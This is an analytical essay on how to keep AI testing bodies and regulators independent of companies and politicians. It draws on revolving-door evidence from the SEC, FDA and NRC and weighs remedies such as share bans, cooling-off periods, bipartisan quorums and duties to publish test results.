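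Reputation works less well when patients are demanding a drug. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment made by Biogen, although its advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it worked. Two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in one year, and criticised the FDA for failing to keep proper records of them. Billy Dunn, the official in charge of neurological drugs, left the FDA in 2023 and joined the board of Prothena, another company working on Alzheimer's. No one has shown that he expected to make this move in 2021. Patients' groups that badly wanted a treatment were also pressing him, and he may have thought it kinder to approve a drug that didn't work than to reject one that did.

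### Turnover at the top of the FDA

The FDA has had unstable leadership since January 2025. Sara Brenner was acting commissioner until the Senate confirmed Marty Makary that March. Makary resigned on May 12, 2026 (Inquisitr, *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., took over temporarily. Trump nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent job but withdrew the nomination in November, when several Republican senators seemed to be wavering. On November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Brenner would return as acting commissioner.

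Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Because acting officials can serve only 210 days, the agency could have a succession of temporary heads. Kennedy also chose Jeffrey Vacirca as deputy commissioner for drugs (RAPS, 2026, *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*), a post that does not need a Senate vote.

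Temporary leaders have already intervened in reviews. In April 2025, soon after her first spell as acting commissioner, Brenner told vaccine officials to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which they were widely expected to approve. The agency approved it a month later with unusual restrictions. Brenner also helped run a programme that sped up approval of drugs the administration favoured, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Novavax lost time and some of its competitors gained from the programme, which gives companies reason to cultivate politicians as well as reviewers.

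Turnover was even faster in the posts below the commissioner. Five people led the FDA's drug centre during 2025, and one of them, the cancer specialist Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement about three weeks after taking the job. Prasad, who had studied where cancer reviewers worked after leaving the FDA, became head of the vaccines and biologics centre in May 2025, left at the end of July and returned within two weeks. In March 2025 the department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare reviewers.

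Prasad's predecessor, Peter Marks, had run the vaccines centre since 2016. In March 2025, after disputes with Kennedy over vaccines, the administration forced him out by making him choose between resigning and being dismissed. That autumn he joined the drug company Eli Lilly. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had led the drug centre until January, had already become Pfizer's chief medical officer. A simple count of job moves would treat the two cases alike, even though Marks was forced out. When politicians push out experienced officials, the companies those officials used to regulate are often the employers that most want to hire them.

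## Do these findings apply to AI regulators?

Some of these findings probably apply to AI regulators. Economists have found patent examiners and credit analysts favouring their future employers, and an official at an AI overseer has more to gain from doing so than most of them did. The more encouraging finding, that ambitious officials are tougher, may apply less, because it came mostly from work that outsiders can see, such as court cases, and AI overseers do little of their work in public. The American and British testing centres also need a company's permission to examine its models, whereas the SEC, the FDA and the NRC don't need permission for their inspections.

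### AI compared with finance, medicines and nuclear power

The entries on pay and employers are rough judgments, since nobody has measured the four fields in the same way.

| | SEC | FDA | NRC | AI overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible employers | Hundreds of law firms, banks and funds | Hundreds of drug companies, plus hospitals and universities | A few dozen reactor owners, designers and suppliers | A handful of frontier developers, plus smaller companies and non-profits |
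| Pay gap | Large | Fairly large | Smaller | Very large, mostly because of shares |
| Shares in the companies | Banned for firms the agency directly regulates | Banned for most reviewers | Banned for licensing staff | US: general conflict-of-interest law, with waivers |
| Legal powers | Can demand documents and sue | No sale without approval | No operation without a licence | None at the US and British centres; the EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose fines |
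| Decisions outsiders can check | Lawsuits, but not dropped inquiries | Approvals, and how the drugs later perform | Licences and inspection reports | A few published tests |
| Access | Compulsory | No trial data, no approval | Inspectors work at the plants | Voluntary, except in the EU |

The EU's AI Office most resembles the older regulators, so the earlier findings fit it best. But most of the finance studies compared people who left with people who stayed, and recruits on the office's temporary contracts all have to leave.

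### The pay example with AI shares

The invented financial official earned $180,000 a year and could earn $900,000 in the industry. Suppose the official tests AI models instead, and could move to a company that pays a $315,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in shares. The salary is the bottom of the range Anthropic advertised for research engineers in 2025, and the shares are OpenAI's reported average for that year. The possible raise is now $1,635,000 instead of $720,000. If toughness changes the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, it changes expected pay by $163,500 a year, or 91 percent of the official's current salary, compared with 40 percent in finance.

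This package mixes two companies, and a few enormous awards probably pull up the average. With half as many shares, the ten points are still worth $88,500.

The incentive to be lenient is stronger when there are few potential employers. In the finance example, a heavy fine cut the official's chance of an offer from the fined bank by ten percentage points but raised the chance of an offer elsewhere by four. With only a handful of AI developers, a harsh test might raise the chance of an offer elsewhere by just one point. The tester would then lose $147,150 a year in expected pay from the net drop of nine points, compared with $43,200 for the financial official.

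Companies may want to hire a tester who finds a serious flaw in their model, rather than resent the bad result as the argument so far assumes, because they employ people to look for such flaws before release. This would match the evidence on SEC trial lawyers. But an employer has to know who found the flaw, so the halt to most of CAISI's published evaluations may have weakened one of its testers' better reasons to be thorough.

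Shares that a recruit already owns create a different incentive. If a tester holds $2 million of shares in a former employer and a bad report cuts their value by 5 percent, the tester loses $100,000 even if they never look for another job. The tester might also gain from being hard on a rival company. We can learn little about these effects from the studies of job moves, because the SEC, the FDA and the NRC all restrict such holdings.

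### When a company can say no

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well AI models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). If a testing centre finds a serious weakness and the developer asks it to tone down the report, even an official who owns no shares and wants no company job has a reason to agree, because the centre could lose access to the developer's next model if it refuses. Banning officials from owning shares or requiring a cooling-off period before they join a company would not remove that reason.

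The studies of officials' careers did not measure this risk. The closest evidence is that state bank examiners went easier on large banks, which pay larger fees for state supervision. The examiners risked losing those fees, whereas a testing centre without access cannot do its job.

On September 9, 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the national cyber director's office, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.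 An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. By then Anthropic had held back a model twice in a month, according to Ross Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The administration then changed its mind. On October 12, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that developers could again share models with the institute before release.

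A foreign government interfered, and the institute's large budget and strong staff did not protect it. No one has reported that the institute did anything to provoke this, so it is not a case of a company punishing a tester. There is no sign that the institute softened a finding to get the models back, though outsiders would struggle to detect that.

Companies do have reasons to keep cooperating. Government testers find flaws for them free of charge, and a refusal makes the news, as Anthropic's did. But a company can reduce access less visibly, by giving testers less time or an earlier version of the model. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in April 2025 that it had had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3.

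The EU's AI Office can demand access, but companies can threaten to keep a product out of Europe. Birhane and colleagues include withholding services from a jurisdiction among the ways AI companies pressure regulators.

The United States is also turning to private auditors. On September 30 six companies signed a White House pledge that includes independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pledge as part of a self-regulatory approach. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Auditors whom the companies choose and pay would depend on them for income as well as access, much as rating agencies depend on the issuers whose debt they rate.

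### Research on industry influence over AI policy

Most of the direct research covers how companies try to influence policy, and very little covers what officials then do. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, most of them in the United States, whom they found through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals. "Academic capture", in which companies shape university research through money and computing power, came up in ten of the 17 interviews.

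The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Some did not think it was a major issue yet, while others expected it to become one once governments began enforcing AI rules, as the EU now has. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. But he did this after leaving office, so it is weak evidence about his decisions as a minister.

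None of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thinks bank supervisors did with banks. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main worry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. But the interviews are nearly three years old, and they record the impressions of a small group chosen partly through the researchers' contacts. They also leave out the developers' side.

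Birhane and colleagues counted capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection their group had gathered and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Ten articles described a revolving-door case, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official kept a stake in a company while in public office. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the articles from the group's own collection but only 5 percent of the Reuters ones, so its measured frequency depends heavily on how researchers choose articles.

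Two people labelled each article. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled the differences together, but the low initial agreement suggests that even people who study capture often disagree about what counts. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite little evidence in their comments on AI rules, but that trade associations cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The second finding slightly weakens the evidence against information capture, because companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to the associations that represent them.

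Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who now work in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The project is an advocacy group that wants to keep such people out of a future Democratic administration. It did not count the officials who went elsewhere, so its count cannot show whether AI companies hire an unusual share. The officials its newsletter names worked mainly on defence, security, diplomacy and computer chips, not on testing models. The group also accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out.

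There seems to be no study that compares AI officials' decisions with their later careers. One of the nearest recent studies, *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025), uses ten years of Japanese records on former officials' first jobs, government loans, share prices and contracts with non-profits. It measures what organisations gain by hiring former officials, not how those officials behaved in office. It also finds that ministries create outside jobs for staff whom the market does not want. AI overseers have the opposite problem, because companies badly want their staff.

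A study of AI officials would have too few decisions. A researcher would need about 300 decisions on future employers and 300 on other companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among patent examiners, which was about ten percentage points. The American and British centres have published far fewer tests than that, and a test report is not a simple yes or no. So the lack of evidence against AI officials is not very reassuring.

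### Can overseers manage without former company staff?

People who want overseers to hire from AI companies argue that nobody else knows enough. Frontier developers keep most of their training methods secret, and someone who has trained a frontier model has a better idea of where to look for problems and which tests a company chose not to run. If these people were excluded, officials would still ask the companies for advice, and would then rely on current employees, who have more reason to protect the company than former ones do.

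Others think that universities and non-profits can supply enough people. Testing how a finished model behaves takes skill and access, but not necessarily experience of building one. In July 2023 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Center for AI Safety used openly available models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The FDA hires doctors and statisticians who have never worked for a drug company. Companies also benefit when officials believe that only insiders can judge AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and claim that the people who build AI know there is little to fear.

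But outsiders have ties to the industry too. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a think tank's November report on how to carry out California's frontier AI law, has 13 authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes a dispute over two Biden officials with ties to a Georgetown University think tank. Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside, and named the donor Dustin Moskovitz. The article notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the ties do not prove that anyone took instructions.

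Outsiders also often lack the data to check a company's claims. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies are hard to study and regulate because they restrict access to data.

Outsiders have found flaws in finished models, but companies have seldom let them try to judge training methods or unreleased systems, so it is mostly unknown whether they could. For now, a complete ban on hiring former company staff would probably deprive an overseer of too much of the expertise that work requires.

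The shortage of independent experts may not be permanent. Nuclear power had a similar shortage in the 1950s, but the US Navy and new university departments later trained many engineers who had never worked for a power company. AI could develop a similar supply of experts, but only if someone other than AI companies pays for the computing power needed to train them.

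## Which rules would make AI regulators more independent?

The Slaughter ruling lets the president dismiss almost any regulator at will. Most of the rules that protect regulators from company influence survive it, because they govern what officials may own, earn and do after leaving office rather than whether they can be fired. Independence from politicians is harder to protect, but Congress can still discourage a president from clearing a commission of opponents, and it can require an agency to publish its findings regardless of who runs it.

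### Cooling-off periods

Under the main American cooling-off rule, a senior official may not try to influence their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving. But the official can immediately join a company the agency oversees and advise the colleagues who do contact it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that American laws of this kind are mostly about lobbying. They do little to stop a tester from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there.

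The rule applies only to people whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021 and is about $197,000 in 2026. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the payroll records of 22 million federal employees to test whether people kept their pay below the threshold. It found staff clustering just below it in 33 agencies, including the SEC. It estimates that about half the staff in those agencies were willing to give up pay, $6,400 on average, to stay under it. The SEC was exempt until 2013 and the clustering there began only afterwards, so the rule almost certainly caused it.

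After the rule made an outside job less valuable to SEC lawyers above the threshold, those lawyers stepped up enforcement. This suggests that the hope of a job had made them softer, whereas the older study of the SEC's trial lawyers found that those who left for private firms had been tougher. The newer result is better evidence of cause because it does not depend on comparing people who chose to leave with people who chose to stay. But it covers only senior lawyers at one agency, and the SEC's chair had also announced in late 2013 that the agency would pursue minor violations, which may have changed senior lawyers' work more than other staff's.

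Kalmenovitz and colleagues also simulated doubling the ban to two years, which would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. The effects are small partly because staff can escape the ban by turning down a raise. According to Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, congressional staff do the same to escape a similar lobbying ban.

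Limits on the work AI overseers can take after leaving office should therefore depend on the job they held, not their salary. Hardly any American tester would reach the present salary threshold, because it counts only basic pay, while the $197,200 cap on most civil servants' earnings includes the supplement for expensive cities. The EU's AI Office already has a wider rule. Its staff must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid work that conflicts with its interests.

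Strict limits on the jobs regulators can take after leaving office may put good candidates off. American states introduced such limits for their electricity regulators at different times, which allows comparisons. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to move to the private sector. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found that the laws held down industrial electricity prices for a while but otherwise had little effect. Prices are a crude measure of whether a regulator is doing favours, and states with these laws may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, an AI regulator that already struggles to recruit could lose more expertise under such limits than the electricity commissions did.

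Kempf's narrower ban, which covers only companies that a person has recently judged, would put off fewer people in finance. But in AI, a tester who had examined every frontier developer's models could join none of them. An overseer could keep the ban narrow by assigning each tester two or three companies, though testers would then learn less from comparing rivals. It could also pay departing staff their old salary while the ban lasts, as banks do when a trader leaves for a competitor. If ten people earning $180,000 left each year, paying them through a one-year ban would cost $1.8 million a year, nearly a fifth of CAISSI's budget.

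Britain has changed who applies its rules on jobs after government more than the rules themselves. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic, could not punish anyone. In 2023 Boris Johnson told it about his new Daily Mail column half an hour before the newspaper announced it. The committee called this a clear breach, but nothing more happened. The government closed the committee in October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now vets former ministers' jobs, and the Civil Service Commission deals with civil servants and political advisers.

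The government now also expects former ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance money, which is about £17,000 for a cabinet minister. An AI company could easily cover that. The prime minister appoints the adviser, so independence from serving politicians has not obviously improved.

### Selling shares

A US agency that oversees AI can ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies without a new law from Congress. The SEC, the FDA and the NRC have similar bans in their ethics regulations, which agencies can issue if the Office of Government Ethics agrees. With a ban, a tester could no longer hold $2 million of shares that would lose value if they wrote a bad report. Officials would also no longer have to decide case by case which holdings matter, which was the weakest part of David Sacks's waivers.

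The SEC's experience suggests that recruits should sell their shares in regulated companies when they join, not when they are about to work on a particular company. In 2014 Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White found that shares tended to fall after SEC employees sold them, which raised the suspicion that staff were trading on inside knowledge. The agency replied that most of the sales were forced by its rule against staff holding shares in a company they are working on. That explanation is plausible, but the rule still let employees avoid losses that other shareholders suffered.

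Nobody seems to have measured whether share bans change regulators' decisions. The bans deter some recruits, particularly people from private companies, who may be unable to sell their shares until their employer arranges a sale. A regulator could still hire them, keep them off work on their former employer's models and give them a year to sell. The ban would have to exempt broad index funds, because the large AI companies make up so much of the stock market.

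The Slaughter ruling leaves share bans in place but does not help the people who enforce them. President Trump had already fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics in February 2025.

### Pay, expertise and temporary contracts

The SEC and the banking regulators have their own pay scales, above those of most of the civil service, and Congress could let an AI regulator set its own too. The best evidence that higher pay attracts better people comes from Mexico. In 2011 the government hired community development workers at two salaries, 3,750 and 5,000 pesos a month, and chose at random which towns advertised the higher one. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi found that the higher salary drew applicants who had better test scores and higher previous earnings, and who cared no less about public service. Those were modest jobs, though, and the government was not competing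 with employers who pay ten times as much.

Higher pay does much less to reduce the temptation to please a future employer. In the earlier example, a ten-percentage-point higher chance of a company job was worth $163,500 a year to an AI tester earning $180,000. If the government raised the tester's pay to $400,000, that would still be worth $141,500. An extra $200,000 each for 50 testers would cost $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole budget. The main reason to raise pay is therefore that it would help overseers recruit and keep people.

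Congress can also require expertise by law. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on the safety of nuclear weapons plants, must be respected experts in nuclear safety. But the laws for the FTC, the SEC and even the NRC do not require expertise, according to Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*. An AI law would need careful wording, because requiring senior experience at a frontier developer would limit the posts to people from a handful of companies. Requiring "experience in building or testing AI models" would also admit academics and people from non-profits.

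Kelliher thinks the Slaughter ruling encourages presidents to challenge qualification rules as a burden on their power to appoint. But even Taft accepted in Myers that Congress could set reasonable qualifications, so a simple requirement of technical competence has a good chance of surviving a challenge.

Temporary contracts bring in people with recent experience who would never take a job for life. But everyone on such a contract has to look for another employer, and rating analysts were most generous to their future employers in their last year before moving. An overseer could move testers in their last six months to work that does not concern any one company, such as designing new tests, and offer the best testers permanent posts. The reassignment would take up a quarter of a two-year contract, so it suits contracts of four years or more.

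### Quorums that need both parties

Congress can no longer stop a president from dismissing commissioners of the other party, but it can bar the commission from acting without them. The model clause that Bednar and Phillips drafted before the ruling would require at least two members from different parties for a quorum. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips defends a stricter version that would require both Democrats and Republicans to be in office and free to take part in the decision.

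Phillips argues that this survives Slaughter because it does not protect anyone's job. The president could dismiss every Democrat, but the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. He hoped senators would try the idea in the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that was awaiting a Senate vote in the summer of 2026.

The rule would put an informed critic back on the commission, which matters more in AI than in most fields because outsiders can see so little. But it restrains only a president who wants the agency to work. The Federal Election Commission, the nearest existing example, needs four of its six votes to act, and no party may hold more than three seats, so it often deadlocks. In 2025 it lost its quorum. A president who dislikes AI regulation might be glad if an AI commission also became unable to act.

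Congress could make it less attractive to leave the commission without a quorum by specifying what happens when it lacks one. If companies needed the commission's approval to release their most capable models, they would press the president to fill the empty seats, as the gas industry did when its regulator lost its quorum in 2017. Congress could also let state AI laws apply in full whenever the commission could not act.

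Kelliher, who is drawn to the theory of presidential power behind the ruling, raises three more difficulties:

- A president could ask the courts to strike down a quorum rule that keeps him from both using his power of dismissal and carrying out the law.
- A lifelong Republican could become an independent or a Libertarian just before being nominated. Phillips's version deals with this, but the model clause does not.
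- A president could keep just enough opposition members for a quorum, and the threat of dismissal might make them agreeable.

He expects the Senate to be the best safeguard when the party opposing the president controls it, because senators can refuse to confirm the president's candidates unless the president also nominates theirs. Democrats will be able to do this from January 2027.

Bednar and Phillips suggest another protection, which already exists at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. A member whose term has ended may stay on if leaving would break the quorum. This stops a president from closing a commission by letting terms expire without filling the seats, but a president could still close it by dismissing members.

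### Sharing out the appointments

Four appointers choose the board of California's privacy agency. Congress cannot set up a federal regulator this way, because under the Constitution the president nominates the heads of agencies that make or enforce rules. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in which congressional leaders chose four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members.

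Congress has more freedom with bodies that work for it. Congressional leaders from both parties recommend candidates for head of the Government Accountability Office. The president nominates one, the Senate confirms the nominee, and only Congress can remove that person during the 15-year term. An AI testing office on this model would be about as protected from the president as American law now allows, since Roberts left room in Slaughter for bodies that help Congress with its own work.

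Such an office could not give companies orders. It would also depend on Congress for money, and in 1995 Congress closed its own science advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, by ending its funding. But CAISSI cannot give orders either, and it can lose its director within a week.

Shared appointment can also produce deadlock. The European Parliament and the national governments together choose the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In early 2025 they backed different candidates, and the sitting supervisor had to stay on after his term ended.

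### A duty to publish

A law could require a testing centre to publish a report on each model within a set time of its release, for example 30 days. The report would list the tests, the version of the model, the time the company allowed for testing and anything it refused. Details that would help a criminal could go into a secret annex for Congress. Neither politicians nor companies could then pressure the centre into quietly suppressing a result. Trump's AI Action Plan asked CAISSI to publish evaluations of Chinese models only "as appropriate", which left officials free to halt most of them in June 2026.

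The FDA's history shows that companies often leave out a regulator's findings when they announce its decisions. US law requires the agency to publish its reviews of newly approved drugs, but for decades it kept most of its rejection letters secret. In a 2015 BMJ article, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' own announcements. In 11 cases the company announced nothing. Press releases mentioned only 14 percent of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies told the public.

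There is no evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the British institute's worst findings when they publish its results, but outsiders cannot check.

The main drawback of a duty to publish test results is that companies that test voluntarily may share less. The duty therefore works best alongside a power to demand models. Without that power, the centre should at least have to name the companies that refused access.

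The same law could require officials to record their contacts with companies, which would have exposed Purdue's help with the OxyContin review and the FDA's many dealings with Biogen. The Slaughter ruling does not affect such duties, because they apply to the agency no matter who leads it. A president could still dismiss a director over an awkward report, but only after the public had read it.

### Limits on acting officials

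The Project On Government Oversight's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the Vacancies Act estimates that a president can keep an acting official in a Senate-confirmed post for more than two and a half years. The group supported a bill that would have shortened the time acting agency heads may serve, required them to testify to Congress at least every 60 days, and barred people without relevant experience from the role. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Regular testimony is probably its best idea, since it would take little effort and let senators do some of the questioning they would otherwise do at confirmation.

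While the Senate takes five or six months to confirm a nominee, shorter limits would leave some agencies with nobody in charge. The group would also let more nominees serve as acting officials while they wait. That would have allowed Kirsten Davies to remain acting national cyber director, but it would also let presidents install people before the Senate has judged them.

Slaughter concerns dismissal, so Congress can still change these rules. The Vacancies Act does not cover CAISSI, but a separate law could set a limit for it. For example, the post could pass to CAISSI's most senior career scientist if the commerce secretary had not chosen a permanent director within 210 days.

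### A standards body paid for by industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the money, so the body could pay its staff well and afford the computing power for large tests. At first, companies would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, companies would have to pass them to sell their models in the United States.

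Hassabis does not explain who would choose the board. In the essay he says only that it would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. Axios, which interviewed him, reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wants an independent majority that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. "Independent" would still need a definition, because some of the winners best known for AI have worked for large AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton spent ten years at Google, Yann LeCun spent longer at Meta, and Richard Sutton worked for DeepMind, Hassabis's own company.

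Congress should write the make-up of an AI regulator's board into law, because a regulator that sets its own board rules can later seek to change them. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The settlement gave members from outside the industry a majority on the board. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, November 2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority again. The site is little known, so the report needs confirmation.

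In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Duffy and Tabassi, who helped lead the US testing centre in its early days, compare industry funding to borrowers paying for their own credit ratings before the financial crisis. They would bar industry money from the standards that define a safe model but use it for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible, but someone neutral would still have to pay for the standards, and the obvious candidate is the government.

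A private body's staff do not hold federal office, so Slaughter does not directly let the president dismiss them. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body with the power to block a model would likely need a government agency above it to make the final decision, and the president could dismiss that agency's leaders. Politicians would have less direct control over a private body than over a government regulator, but AI companies would have more influence over it.

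Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day. Gadinis (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026) instead prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (*Financial Crises Teach Us*, 2026) would give self-regulation a narrow role under public oversight.

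The administration was considering a regulator of this kind, with input from industry, according to a July Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later described a draft order that had circulated inside the government but that the president had not signed. Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, but nobody had set it up by early December.

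### A department of AI, or a law for CAISSI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems and says the bill is unlikely to pass. A board of experts would give independent scientific advice. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, does not specify who would choose the board or the department's head. The Senate would have to confirm the head, whom the president could dismiss at will.

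The strictest proposed AI regulator would therefore answer directly to the president, who currently opposes stricter regulation. The bill is unusual in that it would stop development of advanced AI until the department had written its rules, so a president who wanted progress would need a functioning department. In the earlier bargaining example, where regulation runs from 0 to 10, a failed nomination would leave policy near 10. But a senator who wants 6 would still accept a nominee at 2, since 2 and 10 are equally far from 6. Only senators who would be happy with a near-pause could hold out for a strict secretary.

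Putting CAISSI into law is a smaller step. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would formally establish the centre within the Commerce Department under its earlier name, CAISI, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A president could then no longer abolish it or change its legal duties without Congress. But it would stay under the commerce secretary, and a legal footing alone would not have protected Collin Burns. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

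Congress could require whoever dismisses the director to first give it the reasons in writing. It already requires presidents to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving the notice or the reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. A similar rule for CAISI would be just as easy to ignore, and the Supreme Court might not accept it for officials with executive powers. But if the Commerce Department had obeyed such a rule in April 2026, the public would know whether Burns lost the post because of his ties to Anthropic or because of the administration's quarrel with the company.
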